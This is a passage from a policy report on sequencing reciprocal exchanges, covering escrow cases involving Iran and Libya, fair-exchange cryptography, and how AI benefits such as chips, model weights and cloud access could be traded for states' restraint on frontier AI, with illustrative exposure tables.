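| Result | Iran never made the deposit | 80% paid by 2004; the rest came from another fund in 2008 | Nothing spent by October 2024 |

*Three uses of a third-party holder.*

### Iran's uranium in Turkey

In 2009 a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes was running out of fuel. The United States, Russia, France and the IAEA, together called the Vienna Group, proposed that Iran send 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium to Russia in one batch. Russia would enrich it to about 20%, and France would make it into fuel. Iran wanted "100 percent guarantees" that the fuel would come, and suggested a simultaneous swap on Iranian soil or a series of small ones. The providers wanted the uranium out of Iran quickly, and either kind of swap would have left uranium there while they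 made the fuel. Crail's *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran* reports that the head of the IAEA then suggested putting the uranium in escrow in Turkey.

Iran agreed to place uranium in escrow in Turkey in the Tehran Declaration, which it signed with Turkey and Brazil on 17 May 2010. The *Joint Declaration of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs* (Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2010) gave Iran a month to deposit the uranium once the Vienna Group had agreed, and gave the Vienna Group a year to deliver 120 kg of fuel. The uranium would remain Iranian property, and Iran and the IAEA could send observers. If the terms were "not respected", Turkey would return the uranium "swiftly and unconditionally" at Iran's request.

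These terms protected Iran well. They named nobody to judge whether a breach had occurred, so Iran could apparently have recovered its uranium just by alleging one. They also left a later agreement to set the conditions for handing the uranium to the Vienna Group. But the declaration failed mainly because of uranium it didn't cover.

President Obama had endorsed escrow in Turkey in a letter to Brazil's president that April. By then, a deposit of 1,200 kg was much less useful to the providers than in October. That amount, further enriched, would make about one bomb. In October it was roughly three-quarters of Iran's stock, and the remaining 400 kg would have been far too little for a weapon. According to Crail's *Iranian Fuel Swap Still Up for Discussion*, Iran had 2,427 kg by 1 May, so it could have made the deposit and still had enough for another bomb. If the plan had required three-quarters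 of the stock instead of a fixed weight, Iran would have had to deposit about 1,800 kg by May.

Iran had also begun enriching uranium to 20% in February. Its nuclear chief said at the time that Iran would stop if it received the fuel, but on the day of the declaration he said the enrichment would continue regardless. Brazil's foreign minister said nobody had told the mediators that this would be a problem, but American officials disputed his account.

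The Vienna Group sent a letter listing nine concerns on 9 June, hours before the Security Council imposed new sanctions on Iran. Brazil objected in the Council that Iran had had no time to respond (Iran Watch, *Statements by National Governments Regarding the Adoption of UN Security Council Resolution*). American officials believed that Iran had agreed to the swap only to avoid the sanctions. Iran postponed further talks as "punishment", and the uranium never went to Turkey.

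### Libya's Lockerbie account

Libya did make its deposit, paying $2.7 billion in August 2003 into an account for the families of the 270 people killed in the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The sum came to $10 million per victim. A Scottish court had earlier convicted a Libyan agent of the bombing. CBS News' *Libya OKs $2.7B Lockerbie Fund* reports that the Bank for International Settlements in Basel held the money. The state that wanted sanctions relief put up the money, and the governments that could lift the sanctions controlled its release.

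Pounian, one of the families' lawyers, describes the terms in *The Bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 Over Lockerbie*. Each family would receive $4 million when the UN lifted its sanctions, $4 million when the United States lifted certain sanctions of its own, and $2 million when the United States took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The UN lifted its sanctions in September 2003, the United States lifted those sanctions of its own a year later, and the families received both payments. The account needed no inspectors because everyone could see when a government had lifted its sanctions.

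Removal from the terrorism list took longer. After seven extensions of the escrow agreement, Libya refused an eighth and moved the remaining money, more than $500 million, into its own account at the bank. The Libyan official who announced the withdrawal gave no reason, according to Fox News' *Libya Withdraws Lockerbie Victims' Money*.

In May 2006 the United States announced that it would restore full diplomatic relations with Libya and remove it from the list (Blanchard 2009, *Libya*). Libya said in June that it did not owe the last $2 million per family, because the United States had not removed it from the list by the end of 2004, VOA reported. Members of Congress threatened to block money for the restored relations. The chairman of the families' organisation told Good Morning America that the State Department had "dropped the ball".

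The families had no say over when the United States would end the listing, yet they lost money when it was late. The deadline kept Libya's money from being held indefinitely, but it also let Libya get the money back and still be delisted if Washington acted late. Washington then ended the listing before the last tranche was paid, giving up its strongest means of getting Libya to pay.

The families got the money only after a new bargain. Libya still faced lawsuits in American courts, and in August 2008 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion into a fund for American victims of several attacks. Once it had paid, President Bush restored Libya's immunity and had the cases dismissed, according to JURIST's *Libya makes final payment to terrorism compensation fund* (2008). The Sun Journal reported that $504 million of the $536 million due to the Lockerbie families then reached an account run by their lawyers.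 The last-step problem had arisen as soon as Libya expected to be delisted without paying, and it ended when the United States could offer relief from the lawsuits instead.

### Iran's $6 billion in Qatar

In September 2023 Iran released five imprisoned Americans. In return, the United States granted clemency to five Iranians and let about $6 billion of Iran's oil revenue move from South Korea to restricted accounts in Qatar (The Iran Primer, *Iran-US Prisoner Swap*, 2023). The law firm Katten explained that the money could pay only for food, farm goods, medicine and medical devices, and could not go to Iran's government or Iranian companies.

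On 7 October Hamas, a Palestinian armed group that Iran supports, attacked Israel. Five days later a senior Treasury official told members of Congress that the money "isn't going anywhere anytime soon" (Bruce, Scott and colleagues, 2023, *US, Qatar agree to prevent Iran from tapping $6 billion fund*). The Treasury had been reviewing requests for the money one at a time, but now the United States and Qatar agreed to deny them. *U.S. and Qatar Deny Iran Access to $6 Billion From Prisoner Deal* (Crowley and Rappeport, 2023) reports that Iran had not spent any of the money. A year later the Treasury told Jewish Insider (2024) that the funds "remain immobilized".

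Iran had already freed the prisoners, which it could not undo. The United States then blocked the money because of an attack on Israel that had nothing to do with the terms of the swap. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that Washington had kept the right to freeze the funds, as quoted in a letter from Senator Grassley (2023). The accounts therefore protected the United States, which could make sure that Iran didn't spend the money on weapons, but they gave Iran little more security than it had when the money was in South Korea. Under the 2013 interim deal, by contrast, Iran had received its instalments outright. After this experience, Iran understandably wanted the 2026 memorandum to make its frozen funds "fully available for use".

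### Why a third party is hard to avoid

Computer scientists study the same problem for strangers who trade files, signatures or payments over a network. In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give three requirements for a fair exchange. If both parties are honest and want to complete the exchange, each must get what it was promised. An honest party must not have to wait forever to learn the outcome. And if one party cheats, the other must not lose anything of value.

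In 1980 Even and Yacobi proved that no procedure can guarantee all this without a trusted third party. Suppose that Alice and Bob have such a procedure and send each other messages in turn. One of Bob's messages must be the first to give Alice enough to obtain his item. Bob doesn't trust Alice, so he will send that message only if he already has enough to obtain hers. But then he could have stopped just before sending it and ended up with both items, so the procedure isn't fair.

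The proof assumes that each item is handed over whole or not at all, and that nobody can take an item back or force the other party to deliver. Pagnia and colleagues also assume that messages can take any length of time to arrive, so Alice can't tell whether Bob has stopped or is just slow. Governments face much the same uncertainty when a shipment is late.

The result rules out a guarantee against every possible form of cheating, but two parties may still complete an exchange if both have good reasons to finish it. Russia and Ukraine completed theirs without a neutral holder, probably because each shipment was small and both had much to lose by stopping.

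Gradual release drops the assumption that each item must be handed over all at once. Suppose Alice and Bob want to swap two secret keys, each a long string of ones and zeros. They reveal the keys one digit at a time and prove that each digit is genuine. If Bob quits, he is at most one digit ahead, so Alice has at most twice as many combinations left to try as he does. But if Bob's computers are a thousand times faster, he can quit when he needs one more day of guessing, and Alice will need years. Disarmament has a similar weakness, because the last part of a weapons programme may matter far more to one side than to the other.

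Another remedy is the "optimistic" exchange of signatures designed by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in which the third party acts only if someone cheats or a computer fails. This reduces the third party's work but doesn't remove the imbalance between the two signers. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair and timely exchange of this kind, a signer that would rather wait than call in the third party gives its opponent an advantage.

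Physical goods are harder still, because a computer can compare a file with its description but can't tell whether a reactor has been dismantled. For this reason, *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) considers it unlikely that the strongest guarantees for digital goods will ever extend to physical ones. A disarmament deal needs inspectors as well as an escrow holder. Pagnia and colleagues note that one third party can do the checking and another the exchange. These could be the IAEA and a bank.

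They also offer a rule for the order of steps. If the third party can revoke one of the items, its owner should send it first, because the third party can cancel it if nothing comes back. But the owner must not be able to revoke it alone, or it could take the item back after receiving the other side's. The Qatar accounts did not meet this condition, and neither does any sanctions waiver that the provider can cancel by itself.

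### Fixing a declaration without revealing it

Information is especially awkward to exchange because it can't be taken back once disclosed. That was probably one reason North Korea resisted sampling in 2008. A full list of its nuclear sites could also serve as a list of targets if talks failed. Philippe, Glaser and Felten propose in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* that North Korea fix the contents of the whole declaration at the start and reveal them piece by piece.

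They rely on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text, or find two texts that give the same string. If a state publishes the string today and the text next year, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text hasn't changed.

The design lets North Korea reveal its declaration piece by piece, whereas a single hash of the whole declaration would force it to reveal everything at once. A grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, covers the country, and the entry for each point either describes a site or records that there isn't one. North Korea adds a random number to each entry, so that outsiders can't find the contents by testing guesses, and then hashes the entry. It hashes the results in pairs and repeats this through 18 levels until one string remains. It hands over only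 that string, which is short enough to fit on a slip of paper.

North Korea opens an entry by revealing its text and the 18 neighbouring hashes on the way to the top. The inspectors recalculate the final string and check that it matches. They learn nothing about the other sites, which probably number 100 to 200. An entry can have layers, so North Korea could reveal a site's location and purpose first, and the number of warheads there just before an inspection. This would suit an action-for-action deal, since the provider could release a tranche for each site that inspectors confirm.

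The scheme also helps with suspected secret sites. The United States could name a place and ask North Korea to open the entry for it. If the entry describes a site, inspectors can wait to visit it until its turn comes. If it lists nothing there, North Korea has to allow a special inspection. Leaving a site out would therefore be risky, but an enrichment plant that no intelligence agency had noticed would stay hidden. The United States could also search for declared sites by asking about many places, so the parties would probably have to limit the number of requests.

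No third party holds the declaration in this scheme, although its designers call it an escrow. Only North Korea could open the entries, and it could stop at any time. The published string would prevent it from changing the entries, but would neither make it open them all nor show that they were true. The provider would still need to withhold enough benefits to give North Korea a reason to open the later entries.

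Who chooses the order also matters. Suppose 10 of 150 declared sites have false entries. If inspectors visit 20 sites at random, they have a 77% chance of visiting at least one of the 10. If North Korea picks the sites, it can leave those 10 for last, when the provider may have few benefits left to withhold. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that random selection would give the United States more confidence, but expect North Korea might prefer to start with sites that are already known or less sensitive.

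The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a way to choose at random which missile silos to check, without trusting either side to make the choice. A state that has promised to limit its deployed missiles would commit to an encrypted declaration of its silos. Publicly available random numbers would then determine which empty silos it had to show to satellites.

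Weapons also move, so a North Korean declaration would soon be out of date unless the country agreed to keep everything in place while satellites monitored traffic between sites. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a cryptographic "passport" for each warhead, with mathematical proofs that a state is within its treaty limits that keep the details secret. Such a system could track registered warheads, but inspectors or intelligence agencies would still have to find any that a state had not registered.

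## What could an AI bargain exchange, and what could be taken back?

No governments have signed a deal in which states forgo frontier AI in return for AI benefits. Researchers have proposed several versions, with very different obligations for the recipient.

### What the proposals offer and ask for

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the American programme that offered other countries civil nuclear technology in the 1950s. O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop other states from undercutting them.

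In a 2025 paper on four institutions for governing frontier AI, Haydn Belfield proposes access to chips as the reward for regulation. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would certify each state's regulation of frontier AI, and a state without a certificate could not import advanced chips. States would not necessarily have to give up frontier development. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train the most capable models in a joint project.

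A leader could offer knowledge instead. *The IAEA Solution* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, formally models a technology race in which the leader can share what it knows with a rival if the rival agrees to stop racing. The rival gets part of the technology, and both avoid the haste that makes accidents more likely. But the shared knowledge would also help the rival if it went back to racing.

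*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) surveys the possible benefits but does not draft a deal. A provider could share the resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and skilled people. It could also give access to finished AI systems or hand over part of the money AI earns. Some governments might do this to help poorer countries grow, but frontier states could also offer the benefits only to countries that comply with safety rules. In a summary with the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis add that sharing could make losing an AI race seem less bad, which would reduce the pressure to take risks.

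*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most demanding plan. It would postpone AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task, which Scher and colleagues think could cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used to train a model, monitor AI chips and ban research that could make the cap useless. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and states that refused to join might face sanctions. The coalition would build up to the full agreement in stages.

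Under this plan the leaders would also stop developing AI, which limits what they can offer. If they continued, as O'Keefe and Belfield envisage, their models would improve each year and a recipient would have more to lose by breaking the deal. After a general halt, they could offer only the kinds of AI that already exist, which other states may be able to get anyway. But a state would also have less to fear from staying behind if nobody else were making progress.

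Most recipients would have little to dismantle. In January 2025 Dennis and colleagues counted the United States and China as the main frontier states, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) trying to join them. Nearly every other state would give up the option to develop frontier AI rather than a working programme. That is a smaller sacrifice than closing a reactor, but the provider would be providing benefits in return for a promise of future restraint, much as in Spaniel's model of continuing payments.

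### Which benefits could the provider take back?

| Benefit | Time to deliver | What the provider can withdraw | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access to a model | Hours or days | All further use, at once | Finished work and saved answers |
| Cloud computing | Days or weeks, if there is spare capacity | All further use, at once | Data and models it has copied elsewhere |
| Chips | Months, or over a year with a new data centre | New shipments, spare parts and support | Working chips, buildings and power supply |
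| Model weights | Hours | Newer versions only | A working copy, for good |
| Training and know-how | Months or years | Further teaching | Skills and knowledge |
| Money | Days | Future payments | Whatever it has received |

*AI benefits by how easily a provider could withdraw them. The delivery times are rough estimates and leave out the time governments need to approve a transfer.*

With remote access, the model stays on the provider's computers and the recipient sends it questions or tasks. The provider can end this by closing accounts. In 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's newsletter, *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026), the restrictions eased within weeks. Anthropic reportedly got permission on 26 June to release Mythos 5 to an approved group, and on 30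 June it announced that the department had lifted the controls and that full access would return. The controls weren't part of any bargain, so a recipient could lose access this way even if it kept all its promises.

A provider could also default less visibly by slowing the service or substituting a weaker model. The recipient could detect this by running the same test tasks every week.

Withdrawing access hurts only if the recipient has no good substitute. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling quickly. If the provider's best model is worth 100 a year to a recipient and a free one is worth 80, the provider can threaten a loss of only 20 a year.

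Cloud computing means renting chips in someone else's data centre. The provider can cut it off as easily as remote access, but the recipient can use it to train its own models. The recipient keeps any finished model it copies to its own machines before the rental ends. A provider would therefore want to know what its customers are running and to limit how many chips each can use at once.

Chips take much longer to deliver because they need buildings, cooling and a large power supply. The provider can stop new deliveries almost immediately, but chips that have already arrived keep working. The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, halted shipments to the region in November 2026 during an American crackdown on Chinese access to the technology.

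Chips lose their value gradually. If new chips doubled in performance every two years, then after four years a cluster without replacements would have a quarter of the performance of a new cluster of the same size. Engineers could instead design chips that stop working unless the provider renews a licence. That would protect the provider, but a recipient might then hesitate to let hospitals or factories depend on them, as refiners hesitated to buy Iranian oil under the 2026 licence.

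A model's weights are the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, make further copies and remove its safeguards. Once a provider has handed over the weights, it can't take them back. It can only withhold the next version, which matters less if progress is slow. A compromise is to run the model on locked servers in the recipient's country while the provider holds the keys. The recipient would get faster service and more control over its data, but a determined government could seize the servers and try to extract the weights.

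Know-how is just as permanent, and it is slower to deliver. A provider can end a training scheme halfway, but it cannot make engineers forget what they have learned. Know-how is also the benefit most likely to undermine the restraint, since people who can adapt a large model for local use have many of the skills needed to build one.

Money does less to bring a recipient closer to frontier AI, unless the recipient spends it on chips. A provider can pay in instalments, as in the 2013 deal with Iran. Dennis and colleagues also mention shares in AI companies and a global fund. Dividends would give the recipient a reason to comply for as long as the companies made profits. But a government could freeze the shares, as the United States froze Iran's oil revenue.

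Some help is permanent and fairly safe to give. Clare and colleagues suggest that sharing defensive uses of AI, such as better cybersecurity, carries fewer risks than other forms of sharing. For example, a provider could use its model to find flaws in a recipient's power grid and supply the repairs. The repairs would last even if the deal collapsed, and the recipient would not need access to the model, which it could also use to find flaws to attack.

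Remote access, by contrast, leaves the recipient dependent on the provider's goodwill. Clare and colleagues observe that frontier states could use this dependence to influence other countries, and might see that as an advantage.

### How soon could the recipient reverse its restraint?

Almost all the restraints in the proposals resemble a freeze. A state that stops training models still has its chips, data and engineers.

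| Restraint | Checks that already exist | Checks that are only proposals | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips | Sales records, power use, satellite images, intelligence | An international register; challenge inspections | At once for future reports; never for what others have already learned |
| Keeping chips in monitored sites | Export licence conditions, company audits, a pilot system in the UAE | Permanent international inspectors; tamper-resistant monitors on chips | A day, to expel the inspectors |
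| Limiting training runs | Developers' own reports | Checks on what each chip is doing | Hours |
| Closing a project | Visits and interviews, if the state allows them | Monitoring of its chips and former staff | Weeks or months, if the weights and staff remain |
| Banning research | Publications, whistleblowers | Interviews by a coalition's inspectors | Days, by changing the law |
| Shipping chips abroad | Counting the chips | Tracking every new chip from the factory | Months or years, depending on who will sell replacements |

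*AI restraints and the checks on them. The times are rough estimates.*

Scher and colleagues base their agreement on two limits. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model, and any training run above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Two models released in 2025 that anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took an estimated four and five times the 10²⁴ limit to train. States could go on using models like these but could not train new ones on that scale.

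Outside monitored sites, the coalition would also ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A group that small is tolerable because it works slowly. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the cap. A cheat could link ten such groups over the internet and reach the cap in about ten weeks, but would have to hide 160 chips and the traffic between them.

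Large legal clusters are much more dangerous if the recipient breaks the deal. Suppose a recipient has 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips in a monitored data centre, and each performs 2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The cluster could reach the cap in four hours, and a run a hundred times larger would take about 17 days. Inspections every three months would come far too late. The warning time would be days, as for plutonium metal, rather than months, as for low-enriched uranium.

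Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips would report what the chips were doing, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections. These devices still need development. They would have to distinguish training a new model from ordinary use of an existing one, and the boundary is blurred. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, so much of the computing in a training run looks like ordinary use.

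Chips are easier to find because frontier development needs thousands of them, only a few companies can make them, and large data centres use enough electricity to attract attention. Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records with mandatory reporting, intelligence, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. But a register that starts today must also account for chips already sold, including some that were smuggled. A state that declares 95% of its chips could still be hiding the few thousand it needs for frontier development.

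A limit on computing power also weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations, so Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well. Research limits are the hardest restraint to check, since a few people can test ideas on a small number of chips, and satellite images can't reveal an idea. Their plan relies on legal bans, interviews and whistleblowers, and they acknowledge that advances in AI could make the whole plan less effective. If a state discovers a better method, a later ban can't remove that knowledge.

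Inspectors could see that a project had shut down more easily than they could find a secret research group. They could confirm that the building was empty and the staff had new jobs. They could also watch technicians erase the model weights, but they couldn't show that nobody had kept a copy. If a copy survived, the project could resume almost where it stopped.

Shipping chips abroad is the nearest equivalent to Libya flying its centrifuges to the United States. A state that gave up its chips could replace them only if someone sold it more, so the restraint depends on the chip-making countries jointly refusing to sell. A state could also leave its chips with a third country and keep using them remotely for permitted work. It would then lose very little by complying, but it would have to trust the host not to cut it off.

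### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

Since 2025 the United States has licensed AI chips to the UAE in stages, in return for investment and security measures. The UAE has not agreed to forgo frontier AI, and the chips could help its companies develop it. But the exchange shows how a provider releases this kind of benefit in practice.

| Date | American step | Emirati step |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Agrees to support a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi | Promises investment and controls on who uses the chips |
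| October 2025 | Issues its first licences, worth several billion dollars, for American companies there | Makes concrete plans for an equal investment |
| November 2025 | Allows G42, an Emirati AI company, to buy up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent | G42 has to meet security and reporting requirements |
| By May 2026 | First batch of advanced chips arrives | G42 develops a monitoring system |
| July 2026 | Ends licence requirements for government agencies and approved companies | Reaffirms its investment promises |

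*The main steps in the American exchange with the UAE.*

Washington worried that chips or computing time would reach China. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced that the campus's computing power was for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and that the UAE and the US would tighten checks on customers. The two governments also agreed to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025).

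The first licences came nearly five months later. They covered American companies such as Oracle but not G42, which was supposed to get a fifth of the total. Licensing American companies first reduced the risk to the United States, because an American company running chips in Abu Dhabi can cut off a customer there as easily as a customer in Texas. The recipient gets the buildings, but the provider keeps most of the control it has over cloud computing.

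NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a Bloomberg story, reports that the UAE would match the value of the chips dollar for dollar with investment in the United States, as part of a promised $1.4 trillion over ten years. The timing of further licences would depend partly on its investment plans. This is an action-for-action exchange, but an American official would not disclose the value of either side's first step, so outsiders could not tell whether they matched. Some US officials thought that the agreement lacked detailed security conditions and that Washington had got too little for raising the planned limit from about 100,000 chips a year to 500,000.

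In November, the Trump administration gave G42 its first approval, for 35,000 chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That was about a third of the 100,000 a year the company could expect under the plan. In effect, it was a first tranche, and Washington could approve more if G42 complied.

G42 had already removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei as part of a 2024 deal with Microsoft. It then agreed to build a "common operating picture", which would let American officials see who was using its chips. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a pilot that uses cryptography to track every workload in real time and checks whether unauthorised customers are using the chips. If it works as described, it would be useful for an AI bargain too, but a limit on training would also require inspectors to know what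 authorised customers are doing with the chips.

An American statement after a meeting in March 2026 still tied access to "demonstrable security compliance", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). In July the United States went much further. Its new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets Emirati government agencies and eight American companies receive AI chips without a licence. G42 and its affiliate Core42 can do the same, but only until 6 April 2027. To stay on the list of exempt recipients after that, they must become American companies or apply for a new approval. Other companies in the UAE, including state-owned corporations that are not on the list, still need a licence.

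The United States gave up a good deal of control by doing this. When every shipment needed a licence, officials could hold back a single shipment over a small violation. A former Commerce Department official said the new system left no room for debate inside the administration (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Washington can still change the rule, but removing an ally's leading AI company from a list is a much bigger step than delaying one shipment. The expiry date restores some leverage, because G42 loses its access if officials do nothing.

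The timing also involved more than chips and investment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites Emirati support for American security interests, including the war against Iran that began in February. The UAE thus gained a benefit for conduct outside the deal, much as North Korea had suffered a penalty at Banco Delta Asia for conduct outside its nuclear deal. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that an Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of a Trump family cryptocurrency company, and pointed to reports that technology might be leaking to China. An American under secretary of state had told Congress in February that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties with China.

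Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the first two campus buildings, with a capacity of 200 megawatts, were complete by December 2026. That capacity, reached 19 months after the announcement, is 4% of the planned total and matches the 2026 target in Al Otaiba's *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025).

The rest of the campus may be split up. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and Iran later named the campus as a target. Planners now want smaller sites across the country, some of them underground, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), which cites a Reuters report. It is unclear whether anyone has approved the plan. These sites would be safer from missiles than a single campus, but harder for inspectors to monitor under an agreement like the one Scher and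 colleagues propose.

Analysts quoted in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) expected Nvidia's existing Gulf contracts to survive the departure of its chief executive in November. Members of Congress were pressing for tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill, although the executive branch decides on export licences.

G42 has looked for a way to keep its chip access after April. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a Bloomberg report that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The company has made no final decision. A sale would exchange control of the UAE's leading AI company, which would be very hard to get back, for chip access that a later American government could still restrict.

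## In what order should an AI bargain's steps come?

If the UAE had also promised to hold back its own AI, the two governments would have had to decide whether the restraint should start before, when or after G42's chips arrived.

### Restraint first, benefits first or small steps?

A provider that wants restraint first can argue that even a short breach might achieve a lot. North Korea needed months to turn its spent fuel into another bomb's worth of plutonium, and one more bomb did not make the next one much easier to build. A frontier model, however, might help its owner develop better models, so a lead of a few months could grow. Even if the provider cut off every benefit the day after the breach, it might not catch up. Scher and colleagues add that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control every use of that system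 as well as the training of new ones. If the early benefits include chips, inspectors also have more hardware to track.

This argument applies mainly to recipients already close to the frontier, because a country with no frontier project could do little with a short lapse.

The recipient can reply that it is making the permanent sacrifice. Its best engineers will leave, and the frontier will advance unless the provider stops too. If the restriction were lifted after three years, the recipient could compete again but would not regain its former position. It would also be bargaining with a stronger provider that had less need of its cooperation. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and each year of compliance makes it worse. The provider can offer remote access early at little risk because it can end that access in minutes, but this also makes the access poor compensation for a permanent loss.

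Benefits are easier to divide into small, matched steps than restraint is. A provider can supply computing by the hour and adjust the amount every week. But a recipient that halts 90% of its training may not reduce the danger by 90%, because the remaining 10% may be enough to train a frontier model. The parties can instead divide a halt by time, with the provider supplying another month of computing after each verified month. The recipient then never goes long without receiving something in return, but a secret project can stay hidden for as long as it could if the halt were not divided.

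### The six stages of Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues describe six stages leading to their agreement, which they present as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries begin tracking chips. In the second, they exchange confidential yearly accounts of their most important AI systems and the locations of their data centres, and warn each other of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways of checking what chips are doing.

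The limits take effect only in the fourth stage. The fifth is for solving the safety problems, and the sixth for building superintelligence safely.

The reasons for this gradual approach are mostly political. Arms control has often developed this way, and governments can take the early steps before they are willing to accept a halt. Inspectors would also get some practice before much depended on them. But development would continue through the first three stages, none of which has a date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the first three stages took three years, inspectors would need to find clusters 27 times smaller than at the start.

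The scenario contains little about benefits. In the second stage, countries could pool resources so that they gain from AI without running fully independent programmes, but Scher and colleagues do not make this conditional on anything those countries do.

### A four-stage schedule

The schedule below pairs each restraint with a benefit. It assumes a provider that keeps developing AI and a recipient with some chips and a modest frontier project. Each stage lasts six months. The recipient takes its step in the first three months, inspectors confirm it, and the provider delivers the benefit over the next three. The numbers are illustrative.

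| Stage | Recipient's step | Recipient loses | Provider keeps | Provider's benefit | Provider loses | Recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declares its chips | 6 | 4 | Remote access to a model | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Accepts monitoring of its data centres | 4 | 4 | More computing, through the cloud | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | Halts frontier training and lets inspectors verify it | 20 | 8 | Chips, under a long-term supply contract | 18 | 14 |
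| 4 | Complies for another six months | 10 | 8 | Renewed supply | 8 | 7 |

*An illustrative schedule. "Loses" is what a party could not recover after a default, and "keeps" is what the other side could not take back.*

The provider's losses include the harm the recipient could do with whatever it kept, so the provider loses much more by supplying chips than by granting remote access. The recipient loses most in stage 3, when its research team breaks up, and falls further behind in stage 4.

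Adding up the losses and subtracting what each side would keep gives the exposures.

| Stage | Recipient, after its step | Recipient, after the benefit | Provider, after the recipient's step | Provider, after the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | −4 | −2 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 11 | −8 | 10 |
| 4 | 21 | 14 | 2 | 10 |

*Each side's exposure in the same illustrative units, if breaches come to light at once. Negative numbers mean that a party would come out ahead.*

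Neither side risks much in the first year, but in stage 3 the recipient has 25 at stake while it waits for the chips. If the parties split that stage into six monthly exchanges, the recipient would have at most about 13 at stake.

The first renewal raises the recipient's exposure from 11 to 14, and each later one adds another 3, because the recipient loses more by falling behind than it gains from the new benefits it would keep. The provider's exposure stays at 10. The recipient therefore has reason to ask for more durable benefits as the deal gets older.

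The same numbers can be applied to the other two orders. If the recipient took its first three steps before receiving anything, it would have 30 at stake. If the provider delivered the first three benefits before any restraint, it would have 26 at stake. Once both had finished stage 3, their exposures would be 11 and 10, whichever order they had followed.

### A hidden breach, or weights at the start

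Suppose the provider needs three months to discover a breach. The recipient can fake its step and collect the whole benefit for that stage before the provider finds out. This does little damage in the first year. The provider's exposure is 2 if the recipient makes a false declaration in stage 1, and 4 if it fakes compliance with the monitoring in stage 2.

In stage 3, the recipient could use the three months to train a frontier model in secret. If that model harms the provider by 40, the provider's total exposure is 58, with 18 from the supplies and 40 from the model. With monthly exchanges, a recipient that cheated from the start would get only half the supplies, but the provider would still be exposed to 49. Waiting three more months before each delivery would also protect the supplies, but an honest recipient would be exposed to 25 for three months longer, and a dishonest one would still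 have its model.

In the next version, breaches again come to light immediately, but the provider hands over the weights of its best model in stage 1 instead of offering remote access. Assume that the provider permanently loses 30 by doing so and that the recipient keeps 25.

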